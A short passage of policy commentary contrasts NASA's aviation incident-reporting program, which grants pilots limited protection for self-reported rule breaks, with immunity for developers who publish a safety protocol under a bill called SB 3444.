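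American aviation has used a similar bargain since the 1970s. A pilot who accidentally breaks a flight rule and reports it to a NASA program within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection excludes crimes and accidents, and the finding that the pilot broke the rule still goes on record. The airline remains fully liable to injured passengers. The program rewards pilots for reporting near misses, while immunity for publishing a protocol, as in SB 3444, rewards developers for a document written before anything has gone wrong.
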